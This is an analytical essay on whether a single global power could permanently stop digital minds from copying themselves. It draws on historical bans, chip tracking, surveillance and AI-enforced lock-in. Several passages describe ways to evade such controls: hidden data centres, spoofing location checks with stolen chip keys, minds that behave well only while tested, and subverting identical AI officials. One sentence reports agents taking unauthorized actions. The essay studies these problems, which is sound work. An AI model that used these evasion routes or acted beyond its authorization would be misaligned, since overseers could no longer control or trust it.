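Guilds relied on governments to enforce their rules. In 1669 a German town court fined a weaver a maidservant's yearly wage for letting a female servant weave. Most European states blocked imports of cheap ribbons made on a banned loom that wove several at once. Craft guilds became common from about 1100. France kept its guilds until 1791, and several other countries, including Austria and Spain, kept theirs until the 1860s or later.

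Ogilvie has assembled 12,051 qualitative observations about guilds, such as rules and complaints, and 5,333 quantitative ones, such as entry fees, from 23 societies over nine centuries. She concludes that guilds mostly enriched their members and the rulers who protected them, at the expense of customers and of the women, Jews, migrants and poor people they excluded. In his review of *The European Guilds*, the economic historian Jan de Vries (2019) doubts that the size of the database settles the matter, because some observations record events, others only state rules, and others are claims by interested parties. For judging how long guilds lasted, the dates of abolition are much firmer evidence than the estimates of harm.

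### Two restraints still in force

The Amish, a Christian group that began settling in Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century, judge a new technology by its likely effect on family and community. Each congregation has its own rules, which members normally reaffirm twice a year before communion. Many Amish won't have a telephone in the house but will share one in a hut outside. If a baptized member breaks the rules and won't repent, other members may shun that person, limiting their dealings with them.

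The Amish have grown under these restrictions, from roughly 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 now. That is about 3.5 per cent a year, nearly three times the rate of the United States as a whole. They have large families, and most of their children join the church. In Bostrom's terms, a way of life that gives up productivity has gained population share for more than a century.

But the Amish are pacifists, and a powerful state protects their property, so they don't have to defend their farms. In 1972 the US Supreme Court also exempted their children from compulsory schooling after the eighth grade. People who dislike the rules can join the society outside, which removes many of those who might change the rules from within. A singleton could not get rid of its dissenters so peacefully, because there would be no outside society for them to join.

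Many countries banned human reproductive cloning after Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol prohibits human cloning in the states that ratified it, and the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005. The United States has no explicit federal ban. Nobody has yet produced credible evidence of a cloned human.

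The restraint on human cloning has held for nearly thirty years, but few people have had much reason to break it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so parents who tried cloning would be taking a terrible risk with a child. A copy of a digital engineer could start work at once, but a country that cloned its best human engineer would have to wait some twenty years for the clone to grow up and train, and the clone might choose another career.

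| Restriction | Dates | Means of enforcement | What it protected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's gun controls | 1588 to 1860s, about 280 years | Registers, village checks, collective punishment | Public order and warriors' rank | Weakened as outlaws obtained guns |
| Japan's limits on foreign contact | 1630s to 1854, about 220 years | Death penalty for leaving, controlled ports | The shoguns' authority | American warships |
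| Ming ban on private sea trade | 1372 to 1567, 195 years | Resettlement, criminal law, official trade missions | Coastal security and state monopoly | Smuggling and piracy, then a change of policy |
| Qing clearance of the coast | 1661 to 1683, 22 years | Destruction of towns, forced removal | Qing rule | Victory over Koxinga's heirs |
| Craft guilds | About 1100 to 1791 in France, later elsewhere | Licences, courts, import bans | Masters' incomes | Rural industry, reform, revolution and conquest |
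| Amish limits on technology | More than a century | Congregational rules, shunning | Family and community | Still in force |
| Bans on human cloning | Since the late 1990s | National laws, scientific norms | Children's safety and ideas of human dignity | Still in force |

### Why the restrictions ended

Perry's arrival in Japan is the clearest example of an outside rival defeating a restriction. Japan could maintain its limits on foreign contact for two centuries because no foreign power had both the means and a strong enough motive to break them. Meanwhile, other countries developed steamships and better guns. China's restrictions on trade, which outlived the Ming ban in various forms, ended in a similar way. *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (2014), a study of the ban's effects, notes that conflicts with Western powers eventually forced China to abandon its long-held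 principle of self-sufficiency.

Guilds faced domestic rivals. In England, their authority generally stopped at the town walls, and the crown became reluctant to grant charters outside London. Industry grew in places without strong guilds, such as Birmingham and Manchester. Only a quarter of the English guilds that existed in 1500 survived to 1600. In much of the rest of Europe, urban guilds persuaded governments to restrain their rural competitors too, and kept their influence into the late eighteenth century or beyond. This fits Bostrom's argument that protection lasts longer when the protecting power governs all the competitors. But England differed from Germany and Spain in many other ways. De Vries makes the same objection to Ogilvie's suggestion that weak guilds helped northwestern Europe to grow.

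Foreign invaders could end guilds even where the local government protected them. After abolishing its own guilds, revolutionary France forced many of the countries it invaded to do the same.

The Ming dynasty's own subjects and officials undermined its ban more than foreign states did. After the government moved people off the offshore islands, nobody patrolled the harbours there, and smugglers used them as bases. By the early sixteenth century, officials in Guangzhou were accepting ships from all over Southeast Asia, whether or not they were due, because the taxes were useful. Zhu Wan, whom the court put in charge of coastal security in 1547, found many battalions at less than half strength. In one case the soldiers had gone unpaid for twenty months. His campaign against smuggling offended powerful local families, who had him removed.

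Pirate attacks increased when the Ming government enforced its ban on private trade more strictly between 1550 and 1567. *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* puts the increase at 1.3 times greater in coastal prefectures better suited to making silk, where there was more trade to lose. Ho argues that the bans also encouraged smugglers to band together, first in a loose confederation and later under a single sea lord, Koxinga's father. At his peak he commanded about 60,000 men, and the next dynasty had to fight this private navy.

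This is a bad precedent for banning the copying of minds. A singleton begins without rivals, but illegal copying could make some group rich and numerous enough to become a rival. How much people could gain by breaking a ban matters a great deal. Japanese villagers lost little by following the gun rules, but Chinese merchants who obeyed the trade ban gave up their livelihood.

A rule can work even when some people evade it. In 1706, illegal wigmakers in Paris paid guild officials bribes worth one or two years of a journeyman's wages. Ogilvie argues that nobody would pay so much to get around a rule that had no effect. Guilds pushed some competitors out of business and others into a black market, where work was riskier and more expensive. For a policy that aims only to slow the growth of tireless minds, a costly black market might be enough, as long as it doesn't grow faster than the legal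 economy.

Rulers also change their minds, and it can be hard to tell whether they had a choice. Some Chinese historians see the relaxation of the ban in 1567 as a victory for coastal society over the state. Lim thinks the court acted on its own terms, after local experiments had suggested that it could both keep the coast safe and collect customs duties. On her account, evasion made the old policy expensive, but the ban ended because the government found an alternative it preferred. Similarly, the governments of England and the Low Countries gradually found better ways to raise money than selling privileges to guilds. In France, the minister Turgot tried to abolish the guilds in 1776 and failed, and the revolutionary government abolished them fifteen years later.

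A change of ruler is an obvious time to change policy. The Ming ban lasted through the reigns of eleven emperors, and the court relaxed it in the first year of the twelfth. If each succession brings a 5 per cent chance of repeal, a law has a 57 per cent chance of surviving eleven successions but less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving a hundred.

### How far the record applies to a singleton

A singleton has no serious outside competitors, so it could not fail the way Japan's limits on foreign contact did. Every past regime had neighbours, and Assadi argues that the technology for a world government capable of solving global problems did not exist for most of history. He therefore thinks that humanity's failure to choose much of its past is weak evidence about whether it can choose its future. Only the failures that began inside a regime remain relevant: smuggling, officials who ignored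 the law, and governments that gave up.

Past attempts may have failed because of conditions that would change. Ming officials had too few boats to watch a long coast, and better monitoring might have caught more smugglers. Hongwu, the dynasty's founder, could not stop his successors from repealing his ban on private overseas trade after his death, but a digital ruler might not die. If these differences make past failures less informative, they also make past successes less informative. Smugglers would have better technology too, and a hidden copy of a digital mind would be much easier to move than a shipload of silk.

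The successes are also less impressive in subjective time. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, so it would experience the 195 years of the Ming ban in about ten weeks of calendar time, and the nearly 700 years of craft guilds in France in about eight months. If opposition to a rule grows with experience rather than with calendar time, no human institution has lasted long enough to offer much reassurance that a permanent stop would hold.

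The restraints that have not yet failed are easier to maintain than the one Bostrom has in mind. The Amish live under a state that defends them, and cloning a person offers little profit or power. None of these cases is a close precedent, which would require suppressing something extremely profitable, among people able to hide it, for many generations and without help from a stronger power.

### Which cases people remember

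Perrin's story survived the historians' objections partly because it suited people who disagreed with one another. Enomoto suggests it appealed at first to readers who hoped for a world without nuclear weapons. Gun-control advocates still cite it as proof that control can work, while the American gun-rights advocate David Kopel uses it to argue that such control requires a dictatorship. Perrin thought it proved that a prosperous and civilized life was possible without economic growth. The historian Richard Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, thought the story was well told but couldn't see that it proved this at all.

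Enomoto traces Japan's strict gun laws today to the Allied occupation after the Second World War, though people also use the story to explain them. By March 1946 the authorities had confiscated nearly 400,000 military rifles, and in June they banned most private guns. Japan was content to keep the ban when it regained independence in 1952. This success gets less attention than Perrin's, perhaps because a rule imposed by an occupying army with overwhelming power is a less inspiring example.

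Fame also distorts the evidence about how long bans last. Suppose that rulers impose 1,000 bans and each has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing every year. About half will be gone within 23 years, and few people will remember them. Two or so will still be in force after 200 years by luck alone, and people are more likely to write books about those. The evidence could also make bans seem less durable than they are. If a town council once stopped an invention so thoroughly that nobody ever built it again, there may be no record that the invention existed.

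## Could AI surveillance and enforcement make coordination permanent?

Many past restrictions failed because people smuggled, officials disobeyed or rulers changed their minds. AI might help prevent all three, because an AI system can monitor continuously, has no obvious reason to take a bribe and never has to retire.

To keep some kinds of digital mind from spreading, a singleton would have to find the computing hardware, learn what runs on it, recognize forbidden minds, act before they multiplied and keep its own enforcers loyal. In some ways, digital minds are easier to police than people. They can't exist without hardware, and an inspector with access to that hardware can pause a mind, read its memory and question a copy of it. But a digital mind can cross the world in seconds, or be stored for decades as a file that uses no power.

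### Finding the hardware

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips, and three companies supply the fast memory. Inspectors could therefore record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production. Scher and Thiergart (2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) also expect tracking chips from the factory to work better than searching for undeclared data centres.

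Chips that have already left the factory are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips may not be enough to locate them, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

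A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) draws about 10 megawatts. Its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building, so the site is usually recognisable in satellite images. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. With 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container that uses no more electricity than a mid-sized business. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected, though they add that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than public research suggests.

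Inspectors have to find smaller sites when the law sets a stricter limit on training. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements or for verifying them, four of which limit the number of calculations anyone may use to train a model. The strictest limit is 10^24 and the loosest is 10^27. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a hundred of them in one container would reach the strictest limit in under ten months. Reaching the loosest limit in the same time would take 100,000 H100s, which would be difficult to hide. The strictest proposal would also monitor groups of chips as small as about 16 H100s, which use roughly as much power as five electric kettles.

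A ban on copying would be harder to enforce than a limit on training, because running a trained mind takes far less hardware than training one. If a mind needed one H100 GPU, a shipping container could hold the hardware for a hundred illegal copies.

The amount of hardware needed is also likely to shrink. If the hardware needed for each mind halved every year, a population that needs 10,000 H100s today would fit in the container within seven years. Hidden chips wear out, and smugglers couldn't easily replace them if inspectors tracked all new ones. But even if a tenth of the chips failed each year, the rest could run 80 per cent more minds every year at that rate of improvement.

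Efficiency can't improve forever. Once it stopped improving, a million hidden chips that failed at that rate would dwindle to 100 in just under 90 years. A singleton that controlled every chip factory might therefore be in danger for only a century or so. This assumes that nobody builds a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider that infeasible today for frontier chips, but expect it to become easier as illegal projects need less computing power. Scher and Thiergart worry that highly capable AI systems could help develop other ways of making chips.

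### Chip tracking in 2026

Governments don't yet track AI chips in this way, although the United States restricts where companies may sell them. Smuggling continues on a large scale. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

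The most developed proposal would check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster. The method could therefore show that a chip was still somewhere in Texas, though not which building it was in. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could defeat the check by using the key to reply from another device in Texas.

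Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) conclude in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) that such checks, backed by physical inspections, are the most robust and feasible way to verify location. They expect the system to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a non-trivial but feasible cost. They also think its serious shortcomings have received too little attention, and recommend a testing period before regulators require any one method.

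The Chip Security Act, which a US House committee passed in March 2026, would require some way to verify the location of exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview covered by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

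In November 2026, Congress was still considering whether to add the Chip Security Act to its annual defence legislation. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text makes inspections only one of several options and calls them "periodic", not random. An owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move the chips. The text also gives the government up to a year to impose the requirements.

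The Act is a tool for keeping chips from a rival and would apply only to chips in foreign countries. A singleton would have to track chips everywhere, including those owned by its most powerful members.

The US Senate has also passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026) reports that the bill still needed House approval when it passed the Senate in May. Rewards could tempt a human smuggler's employees, but would work less well against Hanson's John Smith, whose illegal workers are all copies of himself. A copy that expected John to delete it might still inform on him for the reward.

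### Knowing what the chips are doing

Nuclear inspectors can look for traces of enriched uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes prohibited calculations from permitted ones. They would need other evidence, such as how much power the chips use and how much data passes between them.

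Inspectors could also require operators to record their computing jobs, then rerun some of them to check that the results match. If inspectors rerun a random 1 per cent of a company's jobs and the company has lied about 100 jobs in total, they have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of the false records. If the company has lied about only one job, the chance is 1 per cent. Such sampling is good at catching large, sustained violations but easily misses a brief one.

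Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring could in principle work at any known site, because inspectors who can't tell what the chips are doing can cut the power. A shutdown is reliable but expensive, so better monitoring would make an agreement easier for governments to accept.

Chips that enforced the rules themselves would need fewer inspections. One design, the Flexible Hardware Enabled Mechanism, would add a programmable device that blocks forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in June 2025 that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the US government could speed up their development by giving Nvidia a defence contract that the company must prioritise.

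The eight agreements and verification schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten compare are all still proposals. In July 2026, staff at AI companies called for tools to pace AI development, but the existing proposals mostly concern how developers train powerful models. To control the evolution of digital minds, an inspector would also have to tell running minds apart. That could be hard, because a digital mind that does accounts tirelessly might use a chip in much the same way as one that does accounts now and will spend the evening on music.

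### Watching people instead of chips

Another way to find hidden computers is to watch the people who might build them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes what near-total surveillance might look like, though his concern is mass destruction. He imagines that someone discovers an easy way for one person to destroy a city. If even one person in a million wanted to use it and no punishment could deter them, civilization might not survive without a way to stop them beforehand.

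In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that face in every direction. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. People may remove their tags only where there are enough other sensors. Encryption does little to protect criminals, because the cameras can record what they type.

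Bostrom calculates that if this system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover everyone for less than 1 per cent of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that would have been about $1.1 trillion, which is slightly over 1 per cent of world output, or under 1 per cent if output is adjusted for price differences between countries. The $140 is a price he thinks the technology might reach, not an estimate of what it cost at the time. He says the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

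Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should build the system. He leaves open whether a technology that dangerous exists, and he does not judge whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh the risks. Surveillance could help a despot crush opposition or a majority suppress unpopular ways of life, and a world government taken over by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. Building the system but leaving it switched off would still create the means for what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

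He suggests reducing this danger by requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system and by showing officials only the information they need. Waiting to build the system until the threat is obvious is also risky, because building it could take many years, while a dangerous discovery might spread in days.

The case for surveillance is weaker when the aim is to stop digital minds from copying themselves. Bostrom's argument supports the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city, but copying oneself could be profitable, and many people might see nothing wrong with it. He also notes that some harms, such as those from greenhouse gases, build up slowly enough that the authorities can punish offenders afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. An illegal digital mind that escapes is more worrying than a polluter who does, because it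 can multiply.

The tags would also stop working once the ones hiding were digital minds, which have no body to tag and could rent computers through front companies. The singleton would have to put its monitors in the hardware, and someone would have to find any hardware without them.

### Recognizing a forbidden mind

Even if inspectors find a computer and get full access to the mind running on it, they still have to decide whether that mind is allowed. Enforcing a rule against unconscious minds would require a test for consciousness, and no such test exists. A rule against minds that want only to multiply would require inspectors to determine what a mind wants.

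Inspectors could interrogate digital minds in new ways. They could put a thousand copies of one mind in different situations and see which copies tried to break the rules. They could also look for the internal processes that produce the mind's choices. But researchers can't yet reliably identify the aims of large AI systems by examining their internals, and a mind that recognized a test could behave well until the test was over. AI companies reported in 2026 that some of their agents had taken serious unauthorized actions.

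Even an accurate test could flag more harmless minds than dangerous ones. If one mind in a million were dangerous and the test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless minds, inspectors would accuse about 10,000 harmless minds for every dangerous one. Two more tests with the same error rate would reduce that to about one, provided that the tests made unrelated mistakes. But if a harmless but unusual way of thinking caused a false alarm on the first test, it might well cause one on the others.

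The singleton could allow only exact copies of approved minds, so that it wouldn't have to judge each mind individually. Like the rule that rewards uploads for matching a registered scan, this rule would be easy to check but hard to combine with learning, because inspectors would have to approve every change or keep resetting the minds.

### Acting before the copies multiply

The faster an illegal population can grow, the more often inspectors must check for it. A population that doubles every month can grow 4,096-fold between yearly inspections but only twofold between monthly ones. Digital inspectors could check often enough, as Hanson's em regulators would. The illegal population in the container would stop growing when it ran out of chips, but it could resume if it stole access to other computers or earned enough to rent them.

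Destroying most of a hidden population would not suppress it for long. If enforcers destroyed 99.9 per cent of it and the remainder could double every month, it would recover in ten months. Enforcers would have to keep finding and destroying the survivors.

Stored copies are even harder to detect, because they need no power and give off no heat. The weights of a large language model can fit on a pocket-sized drive. Even if every illegal mind stopped running, somebody could restart one from a stored copy a century later, during a war or a lapse in enforcement. The singleton would therefore have to keep control of hardware indefinitely, even after it seemed to have won.

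If the singleton only wanted to protect a niche, it wouldn't have to catch every copy. A few hundred illegal minds on old chips would pose little threat as long as the singleton controlled almost all other hardware.

### Enforcers that don't change

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (dated October 2022 by Forethought) that AI could give an institution officials who never disobey and rulers who never need successors. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do all the relevant mental work humans can. They conclude that such AI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that this is likely or desirable.

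A written constitution can survive for centuries while its readers come to disagree about what it means. Finnveden and his co-authors first propose storing values in more detail, for example as AI systems that understand what the founders wanted or as emulations of the founders. Later officials could then ask the emulated founders what they had meant.

Digital files can survive with hardly any errors. Suppose a bit, the smallest unit of data, has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the next check. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance that at least two copies flip and the vote goes wrong is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it is about one in 10^17. More copies and more frequent checks can make the risk arbitrarily small, as long as the errors are independent. Keeping the copies in different places makes it less likely that one fire or earthquake will destroy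 them all.

Even with a perfect record of its values, the institution would need AI systems that sincerely pursued them, and those systems might drift as they learned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest restoring them to earlier versions and having many copies check important decisions. For example, if an AI official that had worked for fifty years wanted to change the constitution, the institution could first run a thousand copies of its original officials, show them the evidence and let them reject the change.

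These systems would also handle enforcement. A human dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd and clerks who will keep the records, and any of them may refuse. If loyal AI systems ran the army, the police and the economy, the institution wouldn't need people's help and could survive their opposition.

Finnveden and his co-authors assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military power agrees to set up such an institution and gives it the means to defend itself. They also assume that people learn how to make AI systems reliably pursue chosen goals, though emulations of trustworthy people might serve instead. Their exceptions include natural disasters too large for any civilization to survive and attacks by another civilization. An institution might also deliberately leave room for its values to change. Distance would also make it difficult to coordinate between star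 systems, because messages take years to arrive.

The paper gives a good answer to the problem of rulers who die or change their minds. It is less helpful about finding hidden minds, because even a loyal inspector will miss a container of illegal copies if it can't tell the container from a supermarket's cooling equipment. Dominance would help, since the institution could control chip production and might be able to wait for the hidden chips to wear out.

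The proposal to have many copies check one another also overlooks that identical minds that saw the same evidence would tend to make the same mistake. If a thousand officials each had an independent 1 per cent chance of approving a disastrous change, a majority would almost never approve it. With a thousand identical minds, the chance of a majority approving it might stay close to 1 per cent. An opponent could also steal one copy, experiment on it until an argument worked, and then use that argument on all the others.

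The institution could reduce this risk by using officials with different designs, which would be less likely to share a weakness. But their values might then differ too. If the institution made more copies of the officials that got the best results and gave them more authority, it would start to select among its own enforcers.

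## Would a single power decay or be captured from within?

The offices within an institution compete for money, staff and attention, and some attract more than others. They also pass on their habits by training newcomers or, if the staff are digital, by copying existing staff. That is enough for selection to occur, even if the institution doesn't intend to select among its officials and has no foreign rival.

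A singleton might split a fixed budget equally between two inspectorates that protect leisured minds. One spends everything on inspections. The other spends a tenth of its money on reports that impress the treasury, so its budget grows by 2 per cent a year relative to the first's. It has 88 per cent of the money after a century and 98 per cent after two. By then, nobody has broken the constitution, but the singleton gets almost a tenth fewer inspections than if the whole budget were spent on them, and nearly all its inspectors work for the office that grew by impressing the treasury.

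Ideas can spread through a government in a similar way. Officials who promote only people with the same doctrine will gradually fill an office with believers, even if the doctrine makes them worse at their jobs. Outside interests will also try to influence the rules. For example, the owners of tireless workers, who pay the taxes that support leisured minds, could get their way without overthrowing the singleton by persuading it to count a paused program as a mind at rest.

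A state with neighbours has some protection against this. If it stagnates, Bostrom notes, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, foreign inventions may reach it, and reformers can point to a better-run country. The inhabitants of a bad singleton would have none of these protections. Because it has no rivals, a singleton can protect leisure, but it can also keep wasting resources. A commenter on *Singleton*, a post about the risks and benefits of world government, adds that conflicts between states would probably turn into conflicts between interest groups within one state.

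Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within its borders, which would restore some of these protections. But the societies would grow at different rates, so the singleton would have to keep the fastest-growing ones from displacing the rest.

### Decay without replacement

Hanson thinks a world government might also decay without anyone trying to capture it. His Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?* starts with software. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines piecemeal, so once-separate parts come to depend on one another, and each change makes the next more expensive. Reorganizing the code helps for a while, but the owners almost always end up replacing the program.

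Laws also become more complicated and harder to change, though rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, industries with very few firms innovate less, and empires rise and fall. Software, industry and civilization have survived because new programs, firms and empires replaced the old ones. A world government would have no competitor ready to replace it. Hanson leaves open whether global governance is more like an open industry or a single ageing firm, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

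Digital officials could deal with some of the complexity. A code of 1,000 rules contains 499,500 pairs that might conflict. That is too many for a human committee to check, but AI lawyers could perhaps check them all in a night. The officials would find it harder to repeal an outdated exception that its beneficiaries wanted to keep.

Not all of Hanson's examples show that institutions become more likely to die as they age. He mentions that firms' failure rate doesn't seem to depend on their age. The evidence that risk rises with age is stronger for states. In a 2023 study that Hanson later added to the post, Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that premodern states became more likely to end over roughly their first two centuries, after which the risk levelled off. But those states had neighbours that could exploit their weakness. A rigid singleton might last a very long time because it would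 have no such rivals.

A government could survive and collect taxes for ten thousand years but still fail for Bostrom's purposes, because its inspectors might be looking for a type of chip that nobody had made for the last nine thousand years.

### A world government that works

Hanson's own invention, futarchy, might produce a much more capable world government. Under futarchy, voters choose measurable goals, and betting markets estimate which policies would best achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, he admits he had overlooked its most worrying use. If a world futarchy's goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might be quite effective at preventing rivals from arising. Meanwhile, its culture could drift and its population shrink comfortably towards extinction.

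Hanson says a world government seems pretty likely eventually, partly because people are eager to decide their future collectively. He thinks one that used existing forms of government probably wouldn't last long, but that a futarchy might. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he guesses that values would converge much faster if central bodies regulated competition than if they didn't. He gives no probabilities for these claims, and he offers the argument about decay as a risk to consider, not a forecast.

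His other worries are about whether a world government would be desirable. He fears that it might commit civilizational suicide, forbid people to settle space or preside over a comfortable decline. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he adds that better government could weaken the competition that has kept cultures adaptive. These are reasons to oppose a world government, but most of them aren't evidence that it would fail. In his warning about futarchy, he even assumes that a single power might suppress its rivals.

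Hanson expects the differences between well-directed and badly directed places to be adaptive in the long run, presumably because the well-directed ones would spread. But a world futarchy would have no neighbours, so if its goal were bad, no better-directed place could replace it. It could also end up optimizing its measurements instead of its goal. If it measured enjoyment by a test that unconscious minds could pass, its markets would favour whatever policies produced the most passes.

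### How such regimes have ended

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan thinks the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived because either foreign armies defeated them or new leaders relaxed the system. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao's death. In an Econlib (2010) post, Caplan blames the Soviet collapse on half-hearted Communists like Gorbachev, and argues that Stalin, in Gorbachev's position, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

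In an Econlib (2005) post about his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", Caplan argues that foreign rivals make it harder for a totalitarian regime to produce the committed successors it needs. The regime could keep future leaders committed by isolating them, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. It therefore has to expose future leaders to foreign influences that weaken their faith. A world government would not face this dilemma because it would have no rivals. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are political movement towards world government and technologies that solve the problem of succession.

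In an Econlib (2008) post, Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He calls this a guess. A contributor to the forum thread *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* looked for serious writing on the subject and found only a handful of pieces, including Caplan's.

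A singleton need not be totalitarian, but to keep a policy permanently it needs either successors who agree with the policy or rulers who never die. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone.

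A Politburo made up of copies of Stalin could continue his rule after his death, but it might still be vulnerable to coups. Every copy would have Stalin's ambition and remember how he had treated his colleagues. Any of them could lead if they only wanted his programme to continue, but if each wanted to be in charge himself, this Politburo would be more dangerous than the original. A reliably loyal army of AI systems would be safer, but somebody might still seize power by gaining the ability to change whom the systems obeyed.

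Digital rulers could also prevent a loss of belief in their regime. MacAskill points out that a regime that designed its citizens could make them sincerely support it, and wouldn't have to watch people it knew would never rebel. People might modify themselves so that no evidence could shake their loyalty. But citizens who can't doubt the regime may also fail to notice when its policies stop working.

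Bad information is harder to eliminate. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state based its share of the grain on those reports, and peasants starved. The regime survived, but its policy failed. A singleton whose inspectors exaggerated their success could similarly believe it had stopped the evolution of digital minds when it hadn't.

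Better monitoring would help, and a digital ruler could question copies of its officials. Regularly restoring the ruler to an earlier state would prevent its values from drifting, but it would also erase everything the ruler had learned since then. If officials restored a founder every fifty years, she would need someone to brief her on the previous fifty, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence her decisions without changing her values.

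### When can a regime last for ever?

If a regime has a constant yearly chance *h* of collapse, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, or roughly e^(−*ht*). At the yearly risk of 0.1 per cent used earlier, its chance of surviving is 37 per cent after 1,000 years and practically zero after 10,000.

Removing most of the causes of collapse would probably only delay it. If succession, coups, loss of belief and bad information each add 0.1 percentage points to a regime's yearly risk of collapse, it has an expected lifespan of 250 years and a 2 per cent chance of lasting 1,000. If digital rulers eliminated three of the four causes, the expected lifespan would rise to 1,000 years and the chance of lasting that long to 37 per cent, but the regime would still almost certainly end within 10,000 years.

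A regime has some chance of lasting for ever only if its risks of collapse in each future period add up to a finite total, and collapse is not certain in any period. The table compares three regimes that each have a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in their first century.

| Chance of collapse in each century | Survives 1,000 years | Survives a million years | Survives a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
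| Always 10 per cent | 35% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 10 per cent divided by the number of the century (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 …) | 74% | 37% | 19% |
| Half the previous century's risk (10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 …) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the risk approaches zero too slowly to prevent an eventual collapse, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows past any number. In the bottom row, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 2, and the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never collapsing.

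Bostrom proposes ever stricter checks to verify that each new mind wants to obey the singleton's basic law and will pass this desire on to its descendants. But the middle row shows that the probability of defection must not only approach zero but do so quickly.

The number of minds matters too. If each century a singleton makes twice as many new minds as in the last and its checks become twice as reliable, the expected number of defectors who get through stays the same. For that number to halve each century, the checks would have to become four times as reliable each time.

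Making defection very unlikely to succeed may be easier than it sounds. If each independent check catches 99 per cent of defectors, adding one more reduces the number who get through by a factor of 100. But checks, like identical officials, can share a blind spot, and adding more would not reduce the risk from a flaw that all of them missed. With a remaining risk of one in a billion per year, the regime would not be permanent, but few people would care about the difference. It would still have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, roughly as long as Earth is likely to stay habitable.

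Nobody could confirm from experience that the risk was so low. After 1,000 years without a collapse, statisticians could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly risk, if constant, was below about 0.3 per cent. The rulers would have to rely on their understanding of how the regime might fail, and that understanding could have the same blind spots as their checks.

### MacAskill on persistence

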